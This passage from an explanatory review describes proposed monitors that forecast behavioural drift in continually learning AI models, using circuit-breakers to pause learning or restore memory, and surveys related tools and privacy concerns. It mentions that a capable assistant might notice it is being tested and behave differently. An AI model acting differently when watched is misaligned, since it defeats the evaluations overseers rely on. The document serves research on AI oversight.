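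Each measurement then becomes a training example for the monitor, consisting of the assistant's state at one time, the interactions that followed and the resulting profile. From many examples, the monitor would learn which states and interactions tend to come before a decline in privacy reasoning. It should also output a calibrated probability of decline. If it assigns a 10% chance to each of 1,000 assistants, privacy reasoning should decline in about 100 of them.

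After release, the monitor would follow each patient's copy of the assistant. If it predicted a decline, or could no longer predict confidently, the circuit-breakers mentioned earlier would pause that copy's learning or restore an earlier version of its memory. Restoring the memory would repair the assistant's state but not undo the effects of any bad advice the patient had already followed.

The measurements would require a lot of computation. With 1,000 copies, 20 pauses and 500 questions per pause, the assistant would have to answer ten million questions before the monitor could learn anything. A capable assistant might also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, as Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge.

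One of the objections they answer is that general-purpose assistants that learn may always be sensitive to small differences or have many attractors, which would make long forecasts impossible. They accept that this could be true, but reply that nobody can tell without running the kind of tests they propose. This is a good argument for starting the research, but it is less useful to a company that has to decide now whether an assistant is safe to release.

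Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep filters that catch an assistant's harmful replies, but they expect these filters to miss new kinds of behaviour or catch them too late. In the medical example, a filter for abusive language would not detect a gradual loss of judgement about privacy.

Another suggestion is to test the assistant after every update, as researchers do with systems that learn a few well-defined tasks. But a general-purpose assistant has too many tasks for that, and the problem of separate copies noted earlier also applies. A further objection is that developers already retrain or attack models before release to try to find out what they could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that those tests do not use information about what happens to a particular copy after release, which a monitor would use.

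Only parts of this system exist so far, and the complete version, with monitors that forecast changes over months and automatically limit learning, is still a proposal. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one early monitor, by Bigelow and colleagues, that predicts how a language model's behaviour will change as evidence accumulates. It works within a single conversation, so it does not cover memories that last between sessions. Benchmarks such as Memora could supply material for a sandbox, but they would need to include users who react and regular pauses for measurement.

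Tools that detect a problem already under way are closer to practical use. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes one for coding assistants, which can forget a user's instructions during long sessions. The tool compares each new user message with short descriptions of good working habits and known mistakes, and warns the assistant if the message is closer to the mistakes. Given one problematic message and one ordinary one, it ranks the problematic one as more worrying 83% of the time. But it checks the user's messages rather than the assistant's replies, and it does not predict future problems.

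Any monitor that follows individual users also needs access to their conversations. Li and colleagues warn that this safeguard could become a reason for unlimited surveillance, and recommend that companies obtain consent, collect as little data as possible and delete it quickly. They also think the evidence required should depend on the product. A tool that converts file formats needs little long-term testing, but a company that sells a personal adviser should be able to show what happens to people who use it for months.
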